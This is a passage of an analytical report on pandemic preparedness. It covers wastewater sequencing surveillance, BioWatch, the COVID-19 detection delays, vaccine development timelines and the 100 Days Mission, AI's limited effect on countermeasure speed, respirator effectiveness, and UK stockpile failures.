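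Long-distance travellers can carry a new disease between continents within a day, which makes aircraft wastewater worth sampling. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) describes work on this by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio with CDC and the company Ginkgo Biosecurity. McLaren notes that detecting viruses can depend more on how much the other microbes in the waste obscure them than on whose waste a laboratory samples. Aircraft sampling is most useful for diseases that arrive from abroad.

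BioWatch, which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started in 2003, is the only system here designed specifically for an attack. It has about 600 air collectors in more than 30 areas. The figure of 12 to 36 hours for its delay comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) gives up to 24 hours for a collector to draw air through its filter, up to 4 hours to take the filter to a laboratory, and up to 8 hours for testing, which makes up to 36 hours in total. The delay falls to 12 hours if the collector captures an organism just before the filter is changed.

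A BioWatch warning within a day and a half could come before the first patients fall ill, which no hospital-based system can do. But BioWatch tests for selected known agents and wasn't designed to track a disease that spreads from person to person, so it played no part in detecting COVID-19. It has also raised false alarms over harmless natural relatives of those agents. GAO found in 2015 that DHS lacked reliable information about what the system could detect.

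DHS has tried repeatedly to improve on BioWatch. It cancelled an automated version in 2014 and a set of smaller upgrades in 2018, then began a replacement that would combine sensors with software for spotting anomalies. GAO warned that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust could set off the sensors, and that nobody had used this kind of software for this purpose in a city. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reports that DHS later paused the project to reassess it.

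The original system, BioWatch, was still running in 2026. DHS's *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026* offered local agencies up to $10 million to operate collectors from May to July. By then, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026), DHS had dissolved the office that ran BioWatch and spread its staff and duties across the department. The trade association AFCEA reports that the 2027 budget request would re-establish the office inside the federal cybersecurity agency and continue to fund BioWatch. In August, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues still recommended that health officials maintain standing ties with the dissolved office.

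### How late governments noticed COVID-19

The International Health Regulations require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. Nobody can enforce the deadline, and a government that expects to lose trade and tourism by reporting has a reason to delay the assessment.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that SARS-CoV-2 had probably been circulating in Wuhan for weeks before Chinese authorities reported it to WHO on 31 December 2019. On 10 January, China's disease control agency shared the first complete genomes through GISAID, an international database, and laboratories elsewhere could begin work on tests and vaccines. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say the agency shared the genomes within 48 hours of obtaining the sequences that identified the virus, but their source is a statement by GISAID, which has an interest in showing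 that its system worked well.

The American delay came after this warning. From 21 January to 23 February, health agencies found 14 cases in the United States, all linked to travel from China. In CDC's account of the period, *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19*, Schuchat (2020) writes that the outbreak "appeared contained through February". On 26 February, officials confirmed the first case with no link to travel, in a Californian who had fallen ill 13 days earlier.

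Jorden and colleagues later estimated from differences between viral genomes from the Seattle area that one lineage from China had begun to circulate there between 18 January and 9 February, with 1 February as the best estimate. That means the lineage spread for about 25 days, with a range of 17 to 39, before officials confirmed a case unrelated to travel. In California, a woman who had not recently travelled abroad fell ill on 31 January and died on 6 February, and tests on stored tissue later showed that she'd had the virus.

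Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite this study for the stronger claim that transmission was under way in several American cities by late January, weeks before any public health action. Jorden and colleagues found "limited" transmission that began in late January or early February, probably from a single importation. Laboratories later tested about 11,000 stored samples from several parts of the country and found the virus in none collected before 20 February. The government had also declared a public health emergency on 31 January, though it then made too little use of it. The delay was serious, but the virus was rarer in those weeks than Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest.

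The stored samples also show how much sooner better surveillance might have found the virus. The Seattle Flu Study, which had been collecting samples from people with respiratory illness since 2018, began testing for the new virus in late February and got its first positive result on 28 February. Its researchers then tested older samples and found no virus in 5,270 collected between 1 January and 20 February. The earliest positive sample dated from 21 February. If the study had tested every sample as it came in, it would have found the virus about a week sooner. It would still have missed the first few weeks of spread, because too few people had the virus for any to turn up among its volunteers.

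### Reading all the genetic material

PCR, like most tests that doctors order, can find only what a laboratory has chosen to look for, so systems that look for known diseases may miss unfamiliar ones. Metagenomic sequencing doesn't require the laboratory to choose a target, because it reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Software compares these fragments, called reads, with databases of known organisms and looks for sequences that are new, are becoming more common, or show signs of engineering.

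Finding a rare virus in wastewater takes an enormous number of sequencing reads, because almost all the genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria and other harmless sources. The price of sequencing has fallen to under $1,000 per billion pairs of reads, about an eighth of what SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO) had estimated two years earlier. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave the NAO $3 million to expand its pilot for a year, with a target of three large sequencing runs a week.

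At the same level of infection, one laboratory sequencing wastewater could find an obvious signal where another would probably find nothing. A modelling study announced in SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* compared several sets of wastewater data. When 1% of a population caught SARS-CoV-2 in a week, the virus's predicted share of all reads ranged from 3.8 in 10 billion to 2.4 in 10 million, depending on which data the researchers used. In a sample of 1 billion read pairs, an average of between 0.4 and 240 would come from the virus.

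The study also estimated the yearly cost of a system that would detect a similar virus before 0.01% of people had caught it. Concentrating the genetic material of respiratory viruses before sequencing cut that estimate by a factor of 24 to 29. This step requires knowing roughly which kinds of virus to concentrate, so it gives up some of the breadth that makes metagenomic sequencing attractive.

In a city of 1 million, an outbreak that starts with one infection and doubles every three days will reach 100 infections (0.01% of the population) after about 20 days and 10,000 (1%) after about 40. A system 100 times as sensitive would therefore detect the outbreak about 20 days earlier, with each tenfold improvement gaining about 10 days. If the improvement comes only from buying more reads, each 10 days gained costs roughly ten times as much as the last.

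These thresholds come largely from models, since nobody has detected a new pandemic this way. A member of the NAO team, when asked whether anyone had tested the system by secretly adding genetic material to samples, said they hoped to begin such tests in the second half of 2025, probably starting by adding simulated sequences to the data.

CASPER, a sequencing network that the NAO helps to run, now typically produces about 1 billion read pairs per sample. The NAO uses the data to identify known pathogens and look for signs of genetic engineering, but this monitoring is small in scale. The American national wastewater system still relies mainly on PCR, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found no system in operation that combined data from sewage, hospitals and sequencing in real time. They want metagenomic sequencing at every American site within five years, while keeping PCR for priority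 pathogens. *Testing wastewater for public health*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a similar combination. Using both methods makes sense because a targeted test like PCR is cheaper and more sensitive when people know what they are looking for.

The evidence so far suggests that AI would mainly make outbreaks of known diseases more frequent. If so, the lack of metagenomic sequencing matters less, because laboratories can already identify those diseases.

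### Money for monitoring

The United States spent about $500 million on its wastewater surveillance system between 2021 and 2024, all from emergency funds. The system has never had a permanent budget. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe a cycle in which money arrives during a crisis, too late to help detect it, and disappears afterwards. They propose a trust fund, like those that pay for American highways and airports, with contracts of five to ten years.

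American states and localities have lost about $11.4 billion in pandemic response money since the start of 2025, according to Abramsky (2026) in *Experts Sound the Alarm*. Those funds paid for much more than surveillance, so the total doesn't show how much detection has suffered. But Armour (2026), in *New Diseases Threaten Public Health as Trump’s Cuts Leave US Unprepared*, links the wider cuts to gaps in surveillance that could let dangerous diseases spread unnoticed. The $3 million for the NAO's pilot was an expansion, but it was very small compared with these losses.

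Public trust affects funding too. Some people worry that governments could use sewage to monitor individuals or stigmatise neighbourhoods, and metagenomic sequencing increases that worry because it can also read human DNA. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend removing human sequences from the data and prohibiting uses such as immigration enforcement unless a law explicitly allows them. Without such rules, they expect some communities to refuse to take part.

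### What a week is worth

If infections double every d days, a response that begins L days earlier faces a fraction of the infections it would otherwise have faced:

fraction = 2^(−L/d)

Suppose an outbreak begins with 10 infections and doubles every three days. By day 30 there will be 10,240 infections. On day 23, seven days earlier, there will be about 2,030, roughly one-fifth as many. The table gives this fraction for other lead times and doubling times.

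| Lead gained | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 5 days | Doubling every 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 63% | 76% | 87% |
| 4 days | 40% | 57% | 76% |
| 7 days | 20% | 38% | 62% |

In a fast outbreak, it matters a lot whether wastewater gives two days' warning or seven. If infections double every three days, there will be about three times as many at the time of a two-day warning as at the time of a seven-day warning.

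The same formula shows how much faster detection would have to become to offset a rise in risk. If AI triples the probability of an attack, as in the earlier example, the harm from each attack has to fall to a third. If harm is proportional to the number of infections when the response begins, a country would need to respond about 5 days sooner to an outbreak that doubles every three days, or about 8 days sooner to one that doubles every five.

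Harm is proportional to early infections only if the response then brings the outbreak under control. If the response only slows the spread, the epidemic may eventually reach almost as many people, and the week's warning will have given hospitals an extra week to prepare. That helps, but much less than avoiding four-fifths of the infections would.

### After the signal

Before officials know how to respond to a wastewater result or a strange cluster of patients, someone has to repeat the test, rule out contamination and find out whether people are ill. If the pathogen is new, laboratories also need a test for it before anyone can trace the outbreak, and in the United States that step failed in 2020. Each delay uses up some of the time gained by early detection. If infections double every three days, officials who act on a full week's warning will face about a fifth of the infections they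 would have faced without it, but if they spend four of those days confirming the outbreak, they will face half.

Officials need to check signals before acting on them, because a system that watches hundreds of sites every day for anything unusual will produce false alarms, and officials who close schools over one will be slower to act on the next. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend that a person review every anomaly before anyone makes a consequential decision. They also want governments to settle beforehand which responses are available, how certain a signal has to be for each, and who decides. A weak signal might justify only extra sampling and a call to local hospitals, which waste little if the alarm is false. A confirmed signal could release emergency money automatically, without a vote in Congress.

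COVID-19 suggests that agreeing on such steps may help as much as better sensors. By the end of January 2020, governments had the virus's genome and a formal WHO warning, yet most waited through February. A signal from sewage a week earlier would have given them more time, but many might still have waited.

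## How quickly can tests, vaccines and drugs be ready?

Vaccine developers were already at work in February 2020, while most governments waited. The United Kingdom authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, 326 days after the genome of the COVID-19 virus became public on 11 January. By then, the official death toll had reached 1.6 million. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is an international organisation that funds vaccine development. According to its report *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), developers finished the first COVID-19 vaccines five to ten times as fast as four earlier vaccines used for comparison.

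### Where the 326 days went

CEPI's dates show how long four of the vaccines spent at each stage.

| Vaccine | Days from genome to first volunteer | Days from first volunteer to late-stage trial | Days from late-stage trial to authorisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 103 | 95 | 128 | 326 |
| Moderna | 65 | 133 | 144 | 342 |
| AstraZeneca | 103 | 35 | 216 | 354 |
| Johnson & Johnson | 193 | 47 | 173 | 413 |

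Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that designing a COVID-19 vaccine took only days. Developers spent most of the time before the first injection making a batch fit for people and checking its safety. Moderna had its first batch 42 days after the virus's genome was published and began giving it to volunteers about three weeks later.

Trials in people took much longer, accounting for 223 of Pfizer-BioNTech's 326 days and 277 of Moderna's 342. In a typical late-stage trial, some volunteers receive the vaccine and others a placebo, and researchers wait until enough of them have caught the disease to compare the two groups. A larger trial reaches that point sooner, so Pfizer-BioNTech recruited more than 44,000 people at 153 sites. AstraZeneca ran trials in South Africa and Brazil because the northern hemisphere had too few cases at the time.

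Manufacturing has no separate column because it overlapped with the trials. AstraZeneca signed its first production agreements in April 2020 and began commercial-scale production in early summer, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Companies could take this risk because governments and other funders were willing to pay for vaccines that might fail. Regulators reviewed results as they arrived, which helped cut filing and approval to less than a month, compared with about a year for the earlier vaccines.

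China and Russia approved vaccines sooner by not waiting for proof that they protected people. China allowed emergency use of Sinopharm's vaccine on 22 July 2020, day 193, after trials had shown an immune response and no serious safety problem. CEPI found no evident harm from these early approvals. But 193 days is still nearly twice the 100 days that CEPI now wants.

### What earlier research contributed

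The 326 days don't include years of earlier work on related viruses. Scientists who had studied SARS and MERS already knew that a vaccine should train the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which coronaviruses use to enter cells. They also knew how to hold the protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which produces a stronger immune response.

Other research had produced vaccine platforms, methods that developers can adapt to a new disease without starting again. An mRNA vaccine, for example, carries genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of the virus. For a new virus, the developer changes the instructions and keeps most of the manufacturing process. In 2016 the US Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) awarded Moderna up to $125 million for an mRNA vaccine against Zika. Moderna could later use safety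 data from its work on Zika and MERS to begin human trials of its COVID-19 vaccine sooner. CEPI had committed up to $19 million to the Oxford platform that became the basis of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine.

A vaccine for a disease without this kind of research behind it could take much longer. CEPI acknowledges that some viruses, such as HIV, may be hard to vaccinate against at all. The 326 days therefore show what developers can do with a head start and almost unlimited funding.

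### From the first dose to wide coverage

The first person outside a trial received a COVID-19 vaccine on 8 December 2020. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say that production on the scale needed to vaccinate everyone in the United States lagged for a year, partly because officials had to negotiate contracts and coordinate suppliers during the emergency.

Poorer countries waited longer for vaccines. In McKinsey's *Accelerating pandemic response efforts*, CEPI's chief executive, Richard Hatchett, says that only about 3% of Africa's population was fully vaccinated by September 2021. Export restrictions had held up deliveries from a major supplier to COVAX, the programme that CEPI, WHO, Gavi and UNICEF had set up to share vaccines fairly. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) notes that more than 40 countries missed COVAX's target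 of vaccinating 20% of their people by the end of 2021, and more than 90 missed WHO's target of 40%.

The vaccines saved many lives, but estimates of how many differ by millions. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, simulated the epidemic in 185 countries with and without vaccines. They estimated that vaccines averted 14.4 million deaths in the first year when they fitted the model to reported deaths. The estimate rose to 19.8 million when they used excess deaths instead, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The same model suggests that meeting WHO's 40% vaccination target would have saved about 600,000 more people.

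*Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower estimate of about 2.5 million deaths averted, with a range of 1.4 million to 4 million, over a longer period. The team calculated this from estimates of how many people caught the virus, how likely they were to die and how well the vaccines protected them. Watson and colleagues also counted people whom vaccines protected indirectly by slowing the spread. But indirect protection accounts for only about a fifth of their total, so most of the gap must come from different assumptions about how many people would have caught the virus and died without vaccines, which nobody can observe directly. Both teams agree that the vaccines saved millions of lives, which is probably as much as anyone can say with confidence.

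### Tests and drugs

Tests can be ready much sooner than vaccines, which need long trials to show that they protect people. South Korea and the United States both authorised a Covid-19 test within 24 days of the publication of the virus's genome, and the delays in American testing came after authorisation.

The quickest way to find a treatment was to test existing drugs. In June 2020, about five months after the virus's genome was published, the British RECOVERY trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among seriously ill patients. The trial had a short consent form, simple rules and the support of a national health service. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that once officials gave such trials priority, the time to complete their contracts fell from 196 days to five. American researchers launched hundreds of smaller trials, many of which recruited too few people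 to give a clear answer. American hospitals weren't used to running large trials together, although the country had plenty of scientists and patients.

New drugs are harder to make quickly because developers can't usually adapt an old one by changing its genetic instructions. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which monitors progress for governments and industry, tracks products for 13 priority diseases. Its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) found drugs in final-stage trials for only three of them and described a drop in funding for new drugs as a critical weakness.

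### The 100 Days Mission

CEPI proposed the 100 Days Mission in 2021, and the G7 and G20 endorsed it. The goal is to have, within 100 days, accurate rapid tests, a first treatment and an authorised vaccine that manufacturers are prepared to produce at scale. The 100 days exclude any time the disease spread unnoticed, and they end when the vaccine is authorised, before most people have had a dose.

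CEPI's plan for vaccines has three stages:

- In the first 30 days or so, developers would adapt an existing prototype to the new virus and make the first batches. Design might take two days.
- In the next 60 days, they would test one or two doses in a rapidly growing group of volunteers.
- Regulators, who would have been reading the data throughout, would make a decision in the last 10 days.

The schedule leaves little room for delay. CEPI estimates that it could take five to seven weeks to make the first batches, even with experience of the platform, and five weeks under ideal conditions to develop the laboratory tests that measure immune responses. Trial results could arrive in eight weeks if the vaccine needs only one dose.

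Speed also depends on work that must happen before an outbreak. CEPI wants libraries of prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, and networks of hospitals and laboratories that run trials continuously. It also wants factories kept "warm", meaning in regular use and ready to switch products within days or weeks, and better surveillance to detect outbreaks sooner. *Preparing for the 100 days mission* (Bennett and Embry, 2025) recommends taking prototypes through early human trials in advance, which would give regulators safety data on a close relative of the new vaccine.

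The hardest requirement is a reliable early sign that a vaccine works. A 100-day schedule is too short to wait for thousands of volunteers to be exposed to the virus, so regulators would have to accept an immune response as evidence of protection. They already do this when manufacturers update seasonal influenza vaccines, but researchers know far more about influenza than they would about a new virus. CEPI would therefore limit the first authorisation to people at highest risk and continue the larger trials.

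CEPI cites Valneva's chikungunya vaccine as a precedent because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had agreed to judge it by immune response. The FDA approved the vaccine in 2023, then suspended it in August 2025 after serious adverse events, mostly in people over 65. It did so for safety reasons, not because immune response had proved a misleading measure of protection. But the vaccine is still an awkward precedent for a plan that would give a new vaccine first to those at highest risk, because in COVID-19 they were mainly old.

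Without such a change in the evidence regulators accept, CEPI thinks combining the best existing methods would cut the total to between 250 and 300 days, which is 26 to 76 days fewer than Pfizer-BioNTech's vaccine took. That estimate assumes developers already have experience with a related virus.

### What a 100-day vaccine might have done in COVID-19

Barnsley and colleagues estimated how many lives an earlier vaccine would have saved. They fitted a transmission model to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. Then they moved the start of vaccination in the model from 8 December to 20 April 2020, 100 days after the genome was published, and estimated deaths to the end of 2021.

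| Scenario | Further deaths averted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine in 100 days, restrictions as they were | 8.33 million | 7.70 to 8.68 million |
| Same, but countries lift restrictions earlier | 5.76 million | 4.91 to 6.81 million |
| Vaccine in 100 days, with more manufacturing and stronger health systems, restrictions as they were | 11.01 million | 10.60 to 11.49 million |

These deaths are in addition to those that the real vaccines prevented. Lower-middle-income countries account for 4.80 million of the 8.33 million, because many of them had a severe delta wave in 2021 before vaccinating many people. High-income countries account for only 1.33 million, because their real campaigns had already prevented most vaccine-preventable deaths.

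The second scenario is probably more realistic than the first, because governments and the public would be unlikely to keep the same restrictions for months after vulnerable people had been vaccinated. If governments had lifted them sooner, fewer lives would have been saved, but the average country would have had about 70 fewer days of restrictions.

The main scenario starts each country's vaccine roll-out 232 days earlier but keeps its actual pace. This overstates how quickly vaccines could have been supplied, because by December 2020 companies had spent months building up production, which they couldn't have done by April. Vaccination in the model also starts on day 100, whereas the Mission's goal for that day is only authorisation and readiness to manufacture. The model also assumes that earlier vaccination wouldn't have changed how the virus evolved. Barnsley and colleagues acknowledge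 the uncertainty about variants and how people would have behaved. The stated intervals include little of this uncertainty, so the estimates look more precise than they are. CEPI paid for the study, though the researchers say they had full freedom in designing it.

The 8.33 million deaths are 57% of the excess deaths in the period. If a 100-day vaccine cut the harm from an AI-enabled outbreak by the same share, 43% would remain. The vaccine would then offset a rise of about 2.3 times in the probability of such an outbreak, but not quite the tripling in the earlier example. It would offset a rise of about 1.7 times if restrictions were lifted sooner, and about four times with the extra investment in factories and health systems. These benefits all depend on capacity that countries would still have to build, so they don't count as protection from existing preparedness.

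### Why the speed of the outbreak matters

Suppose officials recognise an outbreak when 1,000 people have caught the disease, and that total doubles every three days. By day 39, after 13 doublings, about 8 million people will have caught it (1,000 × 2^13). At that rate the total would pass the world's population before day 70, so growth must slow before then as fewer people are left to infect. A vaccine authorised on day 100 would come after most of the infections.

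If other measures, such as distancing and isolation, lengthen the doubling time to 20 days, infections will double only five times by day 100, to about 32,000.

| Doubling time | Infections by day 100 | Infections by day 326 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Most people who can catch it | Most people who can catch it |
| 10 days | About 1 million | Most people who can catch it |
| 20 days | About 32,000 | About 81 million |

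A faster vaccine could achieve much more once other measures have slowed an outbreak. Pfizer-BioNTech's vaccine took 326 days. In the bottom row, where the doubling time is 20 days, about 2,500 times as many people would have caught the disease by day 326 as by day 100. In the top row, bringing the vaccine forward from day 326 to day 100 makes almost no difference.

An authorised vaccine protects people only after they have received it and developed immunity, usually two or three weeks later. If making the first doses, giving them and waiting for immunity took 40 days, the 32,000 infections would become 128,000. CEPI's Melanie Saville similarly told Healio (2022) that the benefit depends on what triggers the response and how long vaccination takes.

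COVID-19 fell between these extremes. CEPI's *What will it take?* reports just over 2 million recorded cases in April 2020, when a 100-day vaccine would have been ready, and almost 70 million in December. By April it was too late to contain the virus with a vaccine alone, but there was still time to prevent most of the deaths. If other measures have slowed an outbreak, a 100-day vaccine can save many lives and give governments a way to end those measures, but it can't stop a fast outbreak by itself.

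### What AI has shortened

So far, AI has helped most with design. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code, a task scientists usually give to specialised biology models. Laboratory tests found evidence that proteins based on the designs attached to all five chosen targets, although specialised models had helped to supply sequences and pick candidates. About 11% of the designs worked, according to UA.News. A protein that attaches to the right part of a virus can sometimes block it, but showing this attachment in a laboratory is an early step, and most of the work of making a drug safe and useful comes later.

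Faster design would save little time for vaccines. If AI had cut the design of the 2020 vaccines from days to minutes, the first authorisation would have come only days earlier. Drugs may benefit more, because finding a suitable molecule is a larger part of the work. IPPS also expects AI to help researchers find new uses for existing drugs, which was the quickest way to get treatments during COVID-19.

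AI has also reduced some of the paperwork. Pfizer used it in 2020 to check trial data as they came in, and had the final dataset ready 22 hours after the last entries. Preparing the dataset normally takes three to six weeks, so this saved more time than faster design could have.

The long stages have changed less. Researchers still have to recruit volunteers, whose immune systems take as long to respond as before. CEPI hoped that computer models might one day predict from early blood samples whether a vaccine will protect people, which would greatly shorten trials. In 2022 it thought the obstacle was limited knowledge of the immune system rather than limited computing power. Better AI could help scientists gain that knowledge, but regulators would still need evidence that the predictions were right before relying on them in an emergency.

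Sherwood-Randall and colleagues expect the time from discovery to large-scale production to become the main weakness as AI speeds up design. The US Strategic National Stockpile holds finished medicines and vaccines that would help in an outbreak of a disease it covers, but it can't expand production of a new product. BARDA pays for development but doesn't reserve factories for a crisis.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a reserve modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which American airlines promise aircraft to the military in an emergency in return for regular government business. The government has activated the fleet three times since 1951. In the proposed reserve, companies would set aside perhaps 10% of their laboratory, computing and manufacturing capacity. Regular practice would matter more than it does for airlines, because a factory has to adapt its process and prove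 the quality of each new vaccine, while an airliner can carry soldiers as it is. They therefore recommend exercises every year or two. Congress would first have to create the reserve.

### Capacity in 2026

IPPS concluded in January 2026 that the 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Scientists had improved vaccine platforms, and ten vaccine candidates had entered their first human trials, but only one, for mpox, had moved into a final-stage trial. Late-stage trials still depended on outbreaks for patients and funding.

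In 2024, research funding fell by 18% for COVID-19 and by 29% for the other priority diseases. Funding for platforms rose by 21%, which was encouraging because platforms can help against a disease nobody has seen before. But the US government was the largest funder of platforms and of research on 10 of the 13 diseases, and these figures are from before it cut funding.

In August 2025 BARDA cancelled 22 mRNA projects with a stated value of $500 million, which IPPS thinks is probably the most the contracts could have paid. The two fastest fully tested COVID-19 vaccines both used mRNA, and CEPI considers a first batch within five weeks most realistic with this platform. The United States also closed a group of research centres for antiviral drugs and Project NextGen, which was developing better COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. Other companies and countries still work on mRNA, but the cuts end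 some early research of the kind that gave developers a head start in 2020.

European governments haven't filled the gap. The United Kingdom is reducing overseas aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027, and France and Germany have announced cuts to global health research. But a European partnership for clinical trials has agreed to work with CEPI on trial capacity in Africa, and CEPI is still developing vaccines against several epidemic diseases. The United States resumed some support for CEPI in 2026, with $50 million for work on a relative of the Ebola virus.

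The fourth report of Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry (Module 4) examined vaccines and treatments and made five recommendations. The Department of Health and Social Care replied on 16 October 2026 in *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 4 report*, which sets out what ministers have acted on and where they plan to do more. Britain started from a stronger position in vaccines and treatments than in testing, since it had run the RECOVERY trial and was the first country to authorise the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine.

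Poorer countries remain the most exposed to a shortage. Before 2021, Africa imported 99% of its vaccines. IPPS now counts ten manufacturers in six African countries that make vaccines or could, and five have signed or begun agreements to receive the necessary technology. Nine African regulators meet WHO's standard for a stable, well-functioning agency. But capacity to run trials is concentrated in a few places. South Africa accounts for 407 of the 429 relevant trials in southern Africa, and Kenyan institutions led only 5 of the 107 trials in Kenya. If rich countries restrict exports again, a vaccine authorised on day 100 could still take a year or more to reach most people in countries that don't make their own.

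## What can protect people before the pathogen is understood?

Respirators, clean indoor air, germicidal light, distancing, isolation and border controls can slow an outbreak from its first days, months before any vaccine is ready. They keep infectious particles or people away from everyone else, so nobody has to identify the pathogen first.

These measures can stop an outbreak together even if none of them could alone. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects, and an outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. Suppose R starts at 3 and three measures each cut transmission by 30%. R falls to 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 1.03, and the outbreak barely grows. A fourth such measure brings R down to 0.72. Real measures overlap (a mask adds nothing for someone who is already at home alone), so the combined effect is usually smaller than this.

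### The case for physical barriers

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who was running Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, explains in *The four pillars* (2025) why barriers suit unfamiliar threats. Governments can list the diseases they fear and develop drugs and vaccines for each. He thinks this works well for natural outbreaks but not against a determined adversary, because nobody can be sure the list is complete. But any pathogen has to enter the body before it can do harm, and a good filter works even if nobody has seen the organism before.

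Other published strategies reach similar conclusions. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, recommends stockpiling reusable respirators for vital workers and cleaning the air in their workplaces. Kevin Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) sets the goal of preventing nearly all infections. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, warns that essential services could break down if people had good reason to fear infection. These plans therefore give priority to the people who run power stations, water systems and hospitals.

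According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Snyder-Beattie, the team behind the four pillars thinks its plan could cut the risk of the worst biological catastrophes by at least half. That reduction depends on equipment that governments would still have to buy.

### Masks and respirators

Surgical and cloth masks fit loosely, so some air passes around the edges. Respirators seal against the face, as *Elastomeric Respirators for COVID-19* explains, so they protect better against airborne particles. Hospitals mostly use disposable respirators, called N95s in the United States. The British stockpile contained a European type called FFP3. Elastomeric respirators, which are common in industry, have a reusable rubber-like facepiece and replaceable filters.

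A respirator's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside. Snyder-Beattie puts this at less than 10 for surgical masks, 10 to 100 for N95s, and 100 to more than 1,000 for elastomeric respirators. If two people wear respirators that have a factor of 100 and also filter exhaled air, the factors multiply, giving a combined protection factor of 10,000.

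These figures apply only while people are wearing the equipment. If someone wears a respirator with protection factor F for a share w of their exposure, the exposure that remains is

remaining exposure = (1 − w) + w/F

Someone who wears a respirator with a protection factor of 100 for 80% of the time still receives about 21% of the exposure, roughly the same as someone who always wears one with a factor of 5. Snyder-Beattie assumes that people would wear respirators properly if infection meant certain death. Patel and colleagues assume near-best-case public compliance to test the equipment separately from human behaviour. In an outbreak no deadlier than COVID-19, many people would probably be less careful.

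Researchers still disagree about how well masks work in everyday use. *Reevaluating Mask Effectiveness*, a sceptical article, reports that most randomised trials from before COVID-19 found little or no effect from masks, and no difference between masks and respirators. It relies on a 2023 review by Cochrane, a network that summarises medical research, which covered 13 trials of medical masks and five of respirators. But *Effects of Face Mask Mandates on COVID-19 Transmission in 51 Countries* (2024) says the same review reached no clear conclusion, and points out that many trial participants didn't wear their masks consistently.

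By contrast, *Evidence of Face Masks and Masking Policies for the Prevention of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) found that 77% of real-world studies supported masks or mask rules. This count doesn't account for the studies' quality, and people who choose to wear masks may also be more careful in other ways.

*Protocol* (2025), the plan for a new review of the research, argues that most of the trials underestimate the benefit of masks because they measured only whether a mask protected its wearer and ignored any protection for other people. Some trials had no unmasked group. In a Beijing trial that *Mechanisms Matter* (2026) describes, one group of health workers wore surgical masks throughout their shifts, another wore N95s throughout, and a third wore N95s only for high-risk procedures.

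Laboratory tests and trials measure partly different things. The tests show how well a respirator can work, while the trials show what happens when researchers give people masks and ask them to wear them. The laboratory results are a better guide for a trained nurse with a well-fitted respirator, and the trial results are a better guide for a government considering giving masks to the public.

### Buying protective equipment in a crisis

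*Module 5 Report* (Hallett, July 2026) examined how the United Kingdom bought protective equipment during COVID-19. Officials had designed the country's stockpile for a single 15-week wave of influenza, for use only in hospitals and only with patients who had symptoms. The Department of Health and Social Care expected care homes, family doctors and pharmacists to buy their own equipment.

Much of the stock was also missing or out of date. In October 2019 England had about 22% of its target for aprons and 24% for gloves. Of the 3.8 million masks it held in January 2020, officials expected only 1.3 million to be usable by April. Wales had no in-date FFP3 masks. In June 2019 scientific advisers recommended buying 20 million gowns, but the board responsible didn't discuss this until October, and buying began only in February 2020. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, had heard that Britain's preparations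 were world-leading, and learned the detailed state of the stockpile only when he asked that month.

England kept its share in one warehouse in Merseyside, which an NHS official described as "effectively a deep-freeze". Workers had to move whole pallets to other depots before anyone could divide them up for delivery. By 19 March, government analysts expected England's aprons and some types of mask to run out in less than two weeks. Scotland had less than a day's supply of long-sleeved gowns and FFP3 masks at one point in April.

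The government had planned for the stockpile to run down. It had "just-in-time" contracts for suppliers to deliver more equipment as needed, and its purchasing company checked every six months that they could. The company activated the contracts on 31 January 2020, but the suppliers couldn't deliver because governments everywhere wanted the same goods, many of which came from China. There was no backup plan. Suppliers that can handle one customer's emergency may still fail when all their customers have one at the same time.

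Officials then had to build a new buying system during the emergency. They eventually obtained equipment at the necessary speed and scale, with help from British manufacturers. But the UK's four governments wasted almost £10 billion of the about £14.9 billion they spent on protective equipment. At $50 each, the wasted money would have bought more than 200 million elastomeric respirators, or about three for every person in the country, though hospitals also needed gowns, gloves and aprons.

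The government also created a High Priority Lane for offers from suppliers, many of whom had connections to ministers or officials. Hallett found no corruption in the final decisions but found favourable treatment, and concluded that the arrangement had damaged public trust. Trust will matter in the next outbreak too, because distancing and isolation depend on people's cooperation.

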